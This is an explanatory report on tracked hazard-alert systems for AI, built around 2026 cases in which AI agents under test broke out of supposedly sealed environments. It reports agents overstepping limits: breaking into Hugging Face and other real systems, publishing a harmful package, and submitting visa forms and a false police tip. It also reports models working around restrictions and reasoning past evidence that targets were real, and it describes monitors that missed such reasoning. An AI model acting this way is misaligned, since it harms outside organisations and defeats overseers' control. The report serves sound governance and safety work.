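# Shared alert systems for AI hazards: required responses, tracking and closure

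## What a tracked hazard alert is

A shared alert system passes a warning about a hazard from the organisation that found it to every other organisation that may have the same hazard, and tracks each one until it has dealt with the problem. Nuclear power, civil aviation, health care and cybersecurity all have roughly similar systems, some run by governments and some by industry. Companies that build AI have ways of exchanging safety information, and some laws now require them to report serious incidents to an authority. Neither these exchanges nor these laws guarantee that another company with the same fault will hear about it, check its own systems and fix them.

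Most of the difficulty is in tracking an alert, since anyone with an address list can send one. To find out months later which recipients acted on it and whether the action worked, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a response and what counts as finished, then follow up with recipients who don't reply.

### Hazards, incidents and near misses

A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. A wrong setting in a test environment is a hazard from the day someone chooses it, even if nothing happens for a year. An incident is an event in which a hazard caused harm or broke a safety control. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

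Usage in the field varies. The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event that led to actual harm and an AI hazard as an event that could have. Other reporting proposals build on this intergovernmental body's wording. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, place the hazard earlier, as a condition of the system. The condition becomes a "situation" when it is exposed to the outside world, and may then produce a near miss or a harm event, both of which they count as incidents. Treating a hazard as a condition is more useful for alerts because two companies can easily have the same faulty setting, but not the same event.

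Definitions also determine which events get reported. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened and leaves out near misses, while California's SB 53 also counts certain deceptive behaviour by a model that raises the risk of catastrophe, before any harm occurs. They found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. This leaves a lot of evidence uncollected. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

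Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, raised the same gap on October 28, 2026, when he proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He said that serious failures and near misses that harm nobody "may not trigger existing reporting requirements", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. A hazard that has not yet produced any event is even less likely to trigger them.

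### Reports, alerts and incident response

An incident report goes from the organisation where something happened to an authority or an exchange. An alert goes to every organisation that may share a hazard. Incident response is the work an organisation does on its own systems to contain the damage and recover. People often confuse the three, so a government that has set up an inbox for reports may believe that it has set up a warning system.

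The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, makes a related distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. In the brief, information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It runs in all directions, takes place before any specific incident, and depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority of an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containment, mitigation and recovery, led by the affected developer's own teams. The Forum also warns that being able to receive reports is not the same as being able to act on them, which matters for the design of any alert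 system.

None of the Forum's three categories is an alert that recipients must answer. Information sharing comes closest because it carries warnings from one developer to others, and the Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement to do this since March 2025. But the Forum's definition doesn't oblige a recipient to reply or to fix anything by a set date. The academic frameworks have a similar gap. Wei and Heim list four things a body can do with a report (share the information, disclose it, audit, or take regulatory action) and observe that the later steps of safety learning, in which someone designs, carries out and monitors a fix, are not yet mature in AI. The sequence that Sidhu and colleagues examine starts with definitions, continues through monitoring and reporting, and ends with analysis.

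The Forum would leave the sharing of near misses and early warning signs voluntary, because companies that fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost competitive edge will share less. This is a weaker objection to alerts that demand an answer than it might seem, because the duty falls on the organisations that receive the warning, not on the one that volunteered it. But recipients may still be afraid to answer, since "yes, we had this fault" creates a document that a regulator or a plaintiff may want to read. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded those reports from discovery in court. An alert system would presumably need similar protection for honest answers.

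Notifying a victim also differs from issuing a tracked hazard alert. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in October 2026 that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident it has identified an incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*). That organisation learns what happened to its own systems, but other developers whose agents could do the same thing get no warning.

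### One alert from start to finish

In this invented case, a developer, Firm A, tests its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) inside a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no route to the internet. The agents need software packages, so the sandbox contains a proxy, a server that hands out approved copies. An engineer reading the proxy's settings for another reason notices that it will also forward requests to any outside website. The logs show that no agent has tried this. The flaw is therefore a hazard rather than an incident or a near miss, and quite likely no reporting law applies.

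A person had to notice the problem, which is fairly common. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Firm A switches forwarding off, which protects only Firm A. The proxy is part of a free sandbox kit that much of the industry uses, so Firm A tells the body that issues alerts. Firm A can guess at a few of the kit's other users. The kit's maintainers know of more, and the cloud companies that host the sandboxes may know of more still. The issuer lists 40 addressees, meaning organisations that will get the alert and whose answers it will track. The list includes testing contractors as well as developers, and it errs towards including too many because an organisation without the kit can say so in a minute.

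The alert describes the hazard and states a required action with a deadline: within ten days, each addressee must switch off forwarding on every copy of the proxy and search six months of logs for requests that went out. Each addressee must reply within five days. The alert also contains a closure condition, which an addressee must meet before the alert counts as finished for it. Here, a request from inside each sandbox to an outside test server must fail, and someone who does not work for the addressee must watch it fail. The issuer should write this condition at the start, because an issuer that defines "finished" only after the replies arrive will be under pressure to accept whatever the addressees have done.

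Thirty-seven addressees acknowledge receipt within a day. The issuer telephones the other three and learns that one of them had sent its alerts to an employee who left in the spring. By the fifth day all 40 have given a response, which can take four forms:

- Eleven are not affected.
- Twenty-two have planned the action and give a date.
- Five have already done it.
- Two refuse, with reasons.

One of the two refusers says its tests depend on forwarding and that it has a second barrier further out. The issuer accepts this if the barrier passes the same test. The other refuser says it will retire the sandbox next month anyway. The issuer rejects this because the hazard exists now and next month is well after the deadline.

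Most of the work then gets done. One addressee searches its logs and finds that an agent did reach an outside website in March. The alert has uncovered an incident, and that addressee must now write an incident report. When an addressee passes the test, the issuer closes the alert for that addressee only and files the evidence, the name of whoever checked it and the date.

Four months later, the kit's maintainers release a new version that turns forwarding on by default again. The issuer reopens the alert for everyone who runs the kit, including three of the eleven who were unaffected in the first round but have since adopted it. It can do this in an afternoon because it kept a record of who answered what, so it doesn't have to start again from Firm A's guesses.

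### How much "closed" can mean

A less demanding issuer could have closed the alert at any of five points, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest: the addressee acknowledges receipt, the addressee declares the action done, an outsider reviews the documents, an outsider inspects the action, and someone tests the effect.

An acknowledgement shows the issuer that a message arrived, but not that anyone able to act has read it. The Straits Times reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and that the company identified the breach in August and told the government on September 10 by e-mail to a public mailbox. Under European aviation law, the addressee of a safety recommendation must acknowledge it and must also reply within 90 days, according to the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. In the reply,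 the addressee must state what it has done or will do and how long that will take, or explain why it will do nothing.

Closure is self-declared when it rests only on the addressee's word that the action is done. Honest error is probably a bigger worry than lying. In the invented case, a company could switch off forwarding on every server it knows about and report in good faith that it has finished, while a contractor's servers go on forwarding. But incentives matter too, especially for the answer "not affected", which takes no effort and ends the exchange. Wei and Heim describe how, when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

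*What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains that addressees must reply to a recommendation within 90 days but need not act on it. The AAIB then has 60 days to grade the reply. A grade of "adequate" means that the AAIB expects the proposed action to address the safety issue, not that anyone has carried it out. For recommendations from before 2019, "closed" generally meant that the AAIB expected no further reply, even if the addressee clearly had no intention of acting. For later ones, it means either that the planned actions are complete or that the addressee plans no action, in which case the AAIB grades the reply "not adequate". Readers have to check the grade to tell these two cases apart. Addressees monitor their own actions and send in updates, so much of what the AAIB knows about completion seems to come from them.

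Verified closure requires at least a check by someone other than the addressee. The easiest check is a review of documents. A reviewer who reads the change records and the log search will notice if the addressee did only half the work or misunderstood the instruction, but not if a server is still running on the old settings because nobody restarted it after the settings file was corrected. The reviewer also sees only the documents that the addressee chooses to send.

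An inspector who goes to the servers and chooses which ones to check closes most of that gap. The hazard can still persist if everyone did exactly what the alert required but the requirement was wrong. For example, the proxy might ignore the setting for one type of request, so those requests still get out even though the inspector sees that the setting is off.

An effectiveness check is a test of whether the action removed the hazard, not just whether someone carried it out. Only such a test can show that the action worked, but it can still miss failures. It covers only the routes the tester thought of, on the day of the test, and a more capable agent may think of others. If the failure is rare, a few clean trials prove little, and the number needed is a statistical question. The next software update can also undo the fix, so people must be able to reopen an alert.

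A higher rung on the ladder does not always include the ones below it. A tester can attack a sandbox without having read any documents, but may then never learn about the contractor's servers, which an inventory would have shown. Not every hazard needs the top rung, since inspectors and testers cost money and most alerts will concern smaller hazards. Even the AAIB, which has legal deadlines behind it, says that it monitors the progress of actions but offers no opinion on whether they work. That may be reasonable where a regulator is ready to do the rest, but where there is no such regulator, nobody carries out the checks at the top of the ladder.

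### Five questions for any alert system

Systems that look alike from outside can differ completely in who has to do what. Five questions bring most of the differences out.

1. Who issues the alert? It could be a regulator, an investigator without enforcement powers, an industry body or the company that found the hazard, and the choice affects both what people will tell the issuer and what the issuer can demand.
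2. Who must answer? A duty to reply is not a duty to act, and a system can impose either one, both or neither.
3. Who decides that the alert is closed? If each addressee decides for itself, closure means whatever the busiest of them needs it to mean.
4. Who checks? The checker may be the issuer, a separate inspector, a competitor's engineers or nobody, and may look at papers, at equipment or at results.
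5. What record remains? An inspector who arrives two years later should be able to see who received the alert, what each addressee answered, what evidence supported closure and who accepted it.

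## The 2026 test escapes and the US federal response

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing acted on real outside systems in at least eight cases. Most of the affected organisations did not know until the developer told them, and the developers themselves often did not know for months. These cases are therefore fairly good evidence of how warnings about AI hazards get passed on when no system exists for doing so.

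### What the agents did

In July Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, detected an AI agent inside its infrastructure, contained it and announced the intrusion. OpenAI investigated and found that the agent was its own. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken in during an internal test of cyber skills, for which the company had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber requests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 agents in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI's other case is the June breach of the Australian health statistics portal.

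Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more break-ins. In each, the company had given a Claude model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a mock network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments Anthropic was using, had misunderstood each other about the settings. One model got into a database that held several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another put a harmful software package on a public registry for about an hour, and the package ran on 15 real systems. The third broke into a company's web application, concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried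 out in January.

Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In another case, reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police site. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

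### How long each warning took

The table gives the dates for each case. Where only the month is known, the last column gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public disclosure | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face found it first | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | 7 to 9 days until OpenAI knew |
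| OpenAI: Australian portal | June | August | September 10 | By late October | 72 to 101 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 88 to 117 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August or later | By September | September | At least six months |
| Anthropic: visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 | At most 161 days for the first |
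| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 81 days |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from Fortune's coverage of it. The dates for Philadelphia come from the police, as reported in the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, though 81 days is closer to three months.

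Most of the delay comes before the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and nine more to tell the police. It took roughly three months to find the earliest of the break-ins at the three organisations and then a weekend to send the notices, although by July 30 it had reached only two of the three. The Australian case is the exception. OpenAI identified that breach in August and e-mailed the government at least ten, and possibly forty, days later.

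Most of the affected parties did not detect the incidents themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic. Only Hugging Face caught the agents itself, and it was facing several hundred of them. If the affected party cannot see the event and the developer is not looking for it, the first warning has to come from someone else, most obviously another developer that has just found the same problem.

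### Whether developers warned each other

The field's best example of the value of hazard alerts so far is probably one that happened more or less by accident, when a public post by OpenAI led Anthropic to check its own records. OpenAI published its account on Tuesday, July 21. Anthropic began searching its test records on Thursday, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by Friday had found three break-ins going back to April, after missing them for up to three months. Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure as the reason it looked.

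It worked because Anthropic chose to read the post as a warning about itself, although nobody had sent it a notice or set it a deadline. Anthropic's own post encouraged other labs to run similar reviews, but nobody was responsible for recording which of them did. Anthropic says it notified Irregular, the affected organisations and the package registry, but it doesn't mention notifying other developers directly.

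Anthropic also had to decide for itself what to look for. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had got out through an open path. A narrow warning to patch the flawed product would have sent Anthropic to check for a flaw it didn't have, and it could have truthfully answered "not affected." It found its own problem because it checked more broadly whether any model in a supposedly sealed test had been able to reach the internet. An issuer who writes an alert around the first victim's particular cause will miss others who have the same exposure for a different reason.

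Even basic facts can get lost when warnings spread through blog posts. Anthropic did an extra audit of two cyber benchmarks it uses because, it wrote, OpenAI's escape had happened during one of them, CyberGym. Common Dreams names a different benchmark, ExploitGym, so one of the two accounts may be wrong. A developer with limited staff and many tests would want to know which benchmark to check first.

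The four break-ins involving Anthropic's models appear to share a cause. In a later alignment assessment (a study of why its models behaved as they did), Anthropic states that the same contractor, an evaluation partner, built the environments for all four, and that a wrong setting left the internet connected each time. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test by another route. The visa forms and the police tip fit neither pattern because those models were working with websites and went further than they should have.

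Four break-ins through environments built by Irregular suggest that it should be among the first to receive an alert. If Irregular had built similar environments for other developers, those might have had the same open path, and it would have been the only company able to identify those developers. Irregular has been running its own investigation since July. Anthropic didn't say whether any other client got a warning. Government testers are exposed too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

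### What the developers changed, and who checked

Anthropic's July post was wrong, or at least incomplete, in three ways, although it reads like an honest account of a problem found and dealt with. All three matter in deciding how much a company's own word should count towards closing an alert.

First, the July search, which relied on AI agents to check 141,006 test runs, missed the January break-in. In August, preparing transcripts for outside review by METR led Anthropic to notice that the search had skipped a set of runs with internet access, including the break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

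Second, Anthropic's explanation changed. In July it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, which made the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further study it concluded that the models had reasoned past clear evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Removing an accidental connection would fix a purely operational failure, but if the models are also at fault, the same hazard exists in every other test, current or future, that has an accidental way out.

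Third, later tests weakened a result that was cautiously presented as encouraging in the July post. The newest model had stopped by itself once it saw that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran that case from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so the first result may have been luck.

To its credit, Anthropic published all of these corrections itself. But an alert closed on July 30 on the company's word would have missed one case and half the cause.

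Anthropic reports substantial changes. It has added monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In its tests of some of these changes, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as not real. In a simulated version of that break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is wary of reading much into the second figure because the models were acting in a simulation and not on real systems. Most safety systems never run effectiveness checks like these, and one check found a fix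 that didn't work, but Anthropic was testing its own fixes.

The model submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, after Anthropic had publicly set out its lessons from July. The July changes were for cyber evaluations, not form-filling tasks like this one. The Khaleej Times reported that in October the company turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In response to the Philadelphia case, it shut down the automated test and added a validation step. Anthropic also said it was modifying its training, because most of the October cases were what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

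As far as the public record shows, no one outside the companies verified closure by confirming that the fixes worked. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation of the incidents, which the two can extend, with access to transcripts and employees. METR may well examine the fixes too, but the terms Anthropic describes don't make it responsible for approving them. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published reports in August on the Hugging Face attack, which involved OpenAI, and METR's report dealt with how the agents behaved and cooperated. The Philadelphia police, who were in no position to do more, checked their own records, found no breach, and passed on Anthropic's description of what it had changed.

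### "Not optional"

President Trump announced a body called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. He has told the federal government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so official documents use the phrase for AI systems of any capability. The force's leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Days earlier, six technology companies had signed a one-page White House accord promising internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

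Anthropic's October disclosures gave the Force its first case. Its leaders told the news outlet Axios that notification and remediation were "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They then told all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

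The reporting obligation came with no account of who owed it, by when, or what would happen if they didn't comply. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Axios report specified neither a way to monitor compliance nor any sanction. According to the White House, the Force's members discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. Two days later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cited the visa forms as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory.

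The Force can use existing law. In The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI safety*, Kupor describes a plan to work through the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, using criminal and civil statutes. Legal experts in the same article doubt that this will be easy, because the anti-hacking and product liability laws were not written with AI models in mind. If those laws do apply, prosecutors could prosecute a company for the break-in, and a late or evasive report would presumably count against it. The threat of prosecution would give the demand for a report some force, but it would also give the company's lawyers a good reason to keep the report short.

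A general federal duty to report cyber incidents has been pending since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Organisations covered by the act would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened. The final rule, which will settle who is covered, was still under White House review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A Senate bill would put a similar 72-hour limit on large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Whether or not European or state law already required a report, such limits would have made little difference to the delays of 2026, because the 72 hours start only when the developer finds out. In Philadelphia, a 72-hour limit would have shortened the 81 days by six.

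The Force's October message went to every company, as an alert would, but it described no hazard. It covered how companies should behave after an incident and gave them nothing to check for in their own test environments. Only Anthropic received anything close to a required action. Clayton said the Force had told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and stop it happening again. He mentioned no deadline and no check on whether Anthropic had done this. According to UA.News, Anthropic responded by assuring the Force that the activity had stopped.

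Kupor seems aware of the problem. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he told CNBC on October 12 that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, and he suggested using outside auditors who would report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify.

Michael was given the job of building a reporting process at the October 15 meeting. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force also started a 120-day period for its recommendations, which ends around February 12, 2027 if it began that day. By December, the visible progress was on the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced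 on December 3 that the signatories would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31. They would also adopt minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Michael's process apparently had no public launch date at that point. The auditors could eventually check fixes, but each will be working for one company.

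### The key practices of October 16

The most detailed federal text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), came out the day after the Force's first meeting. It is the joint work of NIST (the government's standards institute), NSA (its signals intelligence agency) and CISA (its civilian cybersecurity agency). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices, all voluntary, are grouped into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report).

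In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's stated or unstated limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an outsider hijacking an agent with a planted instruction is not mainly a control incident. A control incident doesn't have to harm an outside party. A control near miss is an occurrence that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

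These fit the 2026 cases well, presumably by design. The agencies' examples include agents that contact outside parties without permission and agents that exploit a misconfiguration left by human error. They fit less well when a hazard exists but nothing has happened, since both are about occurrences. On a natural reading, there was nothing to report on the days when the path in Irregular's environments was open but no agent used it.

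The agencies ask for extensive evidence. According to the National Law Review, it includes model weights and intermediate checkpoints, the test environment, network logs, the actions that the system rejected, and time-stamped, tamper-evident logs detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did. The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and models from outside the family involved to cross-check them, which looks sensible given that one of Anthropic's monitors accepted a Claude model's account. Operators are also expected to investigate similar agents for the same failure. The value of keeping records was clear in July, when Anthropic could find break-ins from January and April only because it had kept the transcripts.

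The checks before a restart are the part that most resembles a closure condition. Before agents run again, the operator should do all of the following:

- rebuild the system from versions it has verified
- patch or report whatever flaw the agent used
- confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work
- show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did
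- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains

After an incident during training, the operator must also recover without teaching the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

The replay is the best idea on the list because it tests whether the controls work, not just whether the paperwork is done. But it only shows that they would stop the last escape. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies say that operators should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, and that they should work with independent auditors to assess their controls and monitoring. No outsider has to agree before the agents are turned back on, so in the terms of a tracked alert, this is self-declared closure with unusually good evidence behind it.

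The last three practices cover notification. Operators should tell every party whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only passed through those systems to reach another, and should share timelines and transcripts with that party's incident responders. They should meet any applicable legal reporting duties. They may then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to two federal centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. Where appropriate, they should inform the public as early as feasible.

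The National Law Review expects these voluntary practices to become the standard courts use to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably, and expects the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The agencies do not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, so the Review advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. This is sound advice for one company, but if every company follows it, the after-action reports that others could learn from will stay in legal departments' files.

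### Whether anything comes back out

Most of the federal response moves information towards the government. Michael's process is meant to give officials early warning, and the two federal centres will receive reports. The key practices also ask operators to notify affected parties and, where appropriate, the public. The instruction closest to a warning for other developers is to share lessons along the value chain, which includes model developers and the companies that supply evaluations and infrastructure. Under that instruction, Anthropic should tell Irregular what went wrong, and it has done so. It is unclear whether the value chain includes a rival developer with no part in the incident, and either way nobody is required to send the lesson or act on it.

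Hoefer argues that a body of reports will show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them, and that evaluators, insurers and standards bodies could use it. He is probably right, but only if someone shares the patterns. SC Media's *One report, many missions* explains that the 2022 cyber reporting act directs CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to extract usable warning signs from the reports it receives and distribute defensive measures to prevent similar incidents elsewhere. The published summaries of the AI practices include no similar duty for the agencies that wrote them.

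On November 2, NIST announced Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which records a workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The report includes incident information sharing among its areas for future work, along with a clearer division of responsibility between those who develop, deploy and use models. The workshop took place on May 14, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its participants were not reacting to the summer's events.

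According to MeriTalk, NIST intends to set up a community of interest on incident management to identify new problems, exchange lessons and help shape later guidance. A task group within its AI consortium would bring together organisations that build and evaluate highly capable agents to discuss monitoring and containment. NIST would also revise its main guide to incident response, possibly adding a separate part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, and look at what AI developers need to log. It would examine the particular issues in sharing information on AI incidents, such as how much technical evidence and context a useful report should include. Participants had already found that the prompts and tool records investigators most want may contain private information.

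In a community of interest, an engineer from one company could tell engineers from nine others about an open path to the internet. Those engineers would probably check their own systems for it. NIST's road map does not mention following up to find out whether they did, and it sets no deadlines for its own work.

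## Industry exchanges: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

The largest AI developers set up a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other, sixteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Within weeks of the break-in, a much bigger group of technology companies proposed a second channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Forum's channel is in use, but outsiders can't tell what happens to a warning once it arrives. SAFE would set deadlines, though only for the organisation that had the incident, and it still seems to be a draft.

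### What the Forum's members agreed to

The agreement took about a year to prepare. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated March 28, 2025, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what rival companies could tell each other and what legal protections they needed first. It also did some trial runs, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its reports on malicious actors. These trials covered the first step of an alert, which is working out who ought to know and telling them directly.

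The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information of three kinds:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

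The Forum deliberately kept the list short so that the people who build defences would get information they could use. That is sensible, but the hazard behind Anthropic's break-ins fits the list poorly. It was an open internet connection in a contractor's test environment, which is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. It could count as autonomy on a generous reading, but even then the contractor would not have received the warning, because it is not a signatory.

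Recipients may use what they learn only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving their monitoring and safeguards or generating training data to close a known gap. This limit should reassure a company that its rivals won't turn a warning into a product feature. One of the nine purposes is finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, which is what an alert is for, but the agreement only permits members to do this.

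The Forum has described the agreement in its 2025 announcement, a progress report, a brief and a standing web page, *FMF Information Sharing*. None of these mentions a duty to acknowledge a warning, act on it by a certain date or report back to the company that sent it. The signed contract may be stricter, but the Forum would probably have mentioned such a duty, since it is the term that would most impress a regulator.

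Any Forum member can issue a warning, but nobody has to respond, so no one decides when a warning is closed or checks what was done about it. Whatever records exist stay with the Forum and its members.

The Frontier Model Forum warned in a May 2026 brief that information can fail to reach those who need it most because nobody has been "clearly designated to receive or act on" it. This is close to the argument for named addressees.

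### What the sharing has achieved

In the same brief, the Forum calls its first-year results promising and claims that the shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but its evidence is thin. The Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists the kinds of material members exchanged, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker.

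Neither document gives the number of warnings sent or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. The claim also became stronger between the two. In February it was that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve, and by May it was that the information had led to improvements. Something may have happened in those three months to justify the change. The claim is quite likely true either way, because an engineer who hears of a jailbreak that works on a rival's model will probably try it on her own company's model. But the evidence for closure is the Forum's statement, which presumably relies on what members said about their own fixes.

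The events of summer 2026 give little evidence of whether OpenAI would use the channel, because the company disclosed the incident publicly a day after learning that its agents were responsible. Anthropic's case is better evidence, because the company published its break-ins six days after finding them and reported no direct warning to the other members.

Many warnings also start with people who can't use the channel. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that independent researchers who find a flaw in an AI system have little legal protection and no established way to distribute their findings. Many therefore keep quiet, or tell one developer but not the other companies with the same flaw. Longpre and Appel, with 32 co-authors on the underlying paper, propose a standard flaw report, legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith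 research, and a coordination centre that would send each report to everyone it affects. The centre could draw up a list of who should receive a report, which the Forum doesn't do for outsiders. The Forum plans to widen its agreement, beginning with other frontier AI companies.

### SAFE, step by step

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack became public. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software projects, now runs the Alliance. The Alliance published its draft for SAFE as a request for comments on August 4, about three weeks after the break-in. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits contributors from Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

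The draft invites a much wider group than the Forum does. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, it covers companies that build models and companies that use them, along with cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- got into or exploited someone else's system without authorisation
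- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission

They would also report certain near misses. None of this covers a bare hazard.

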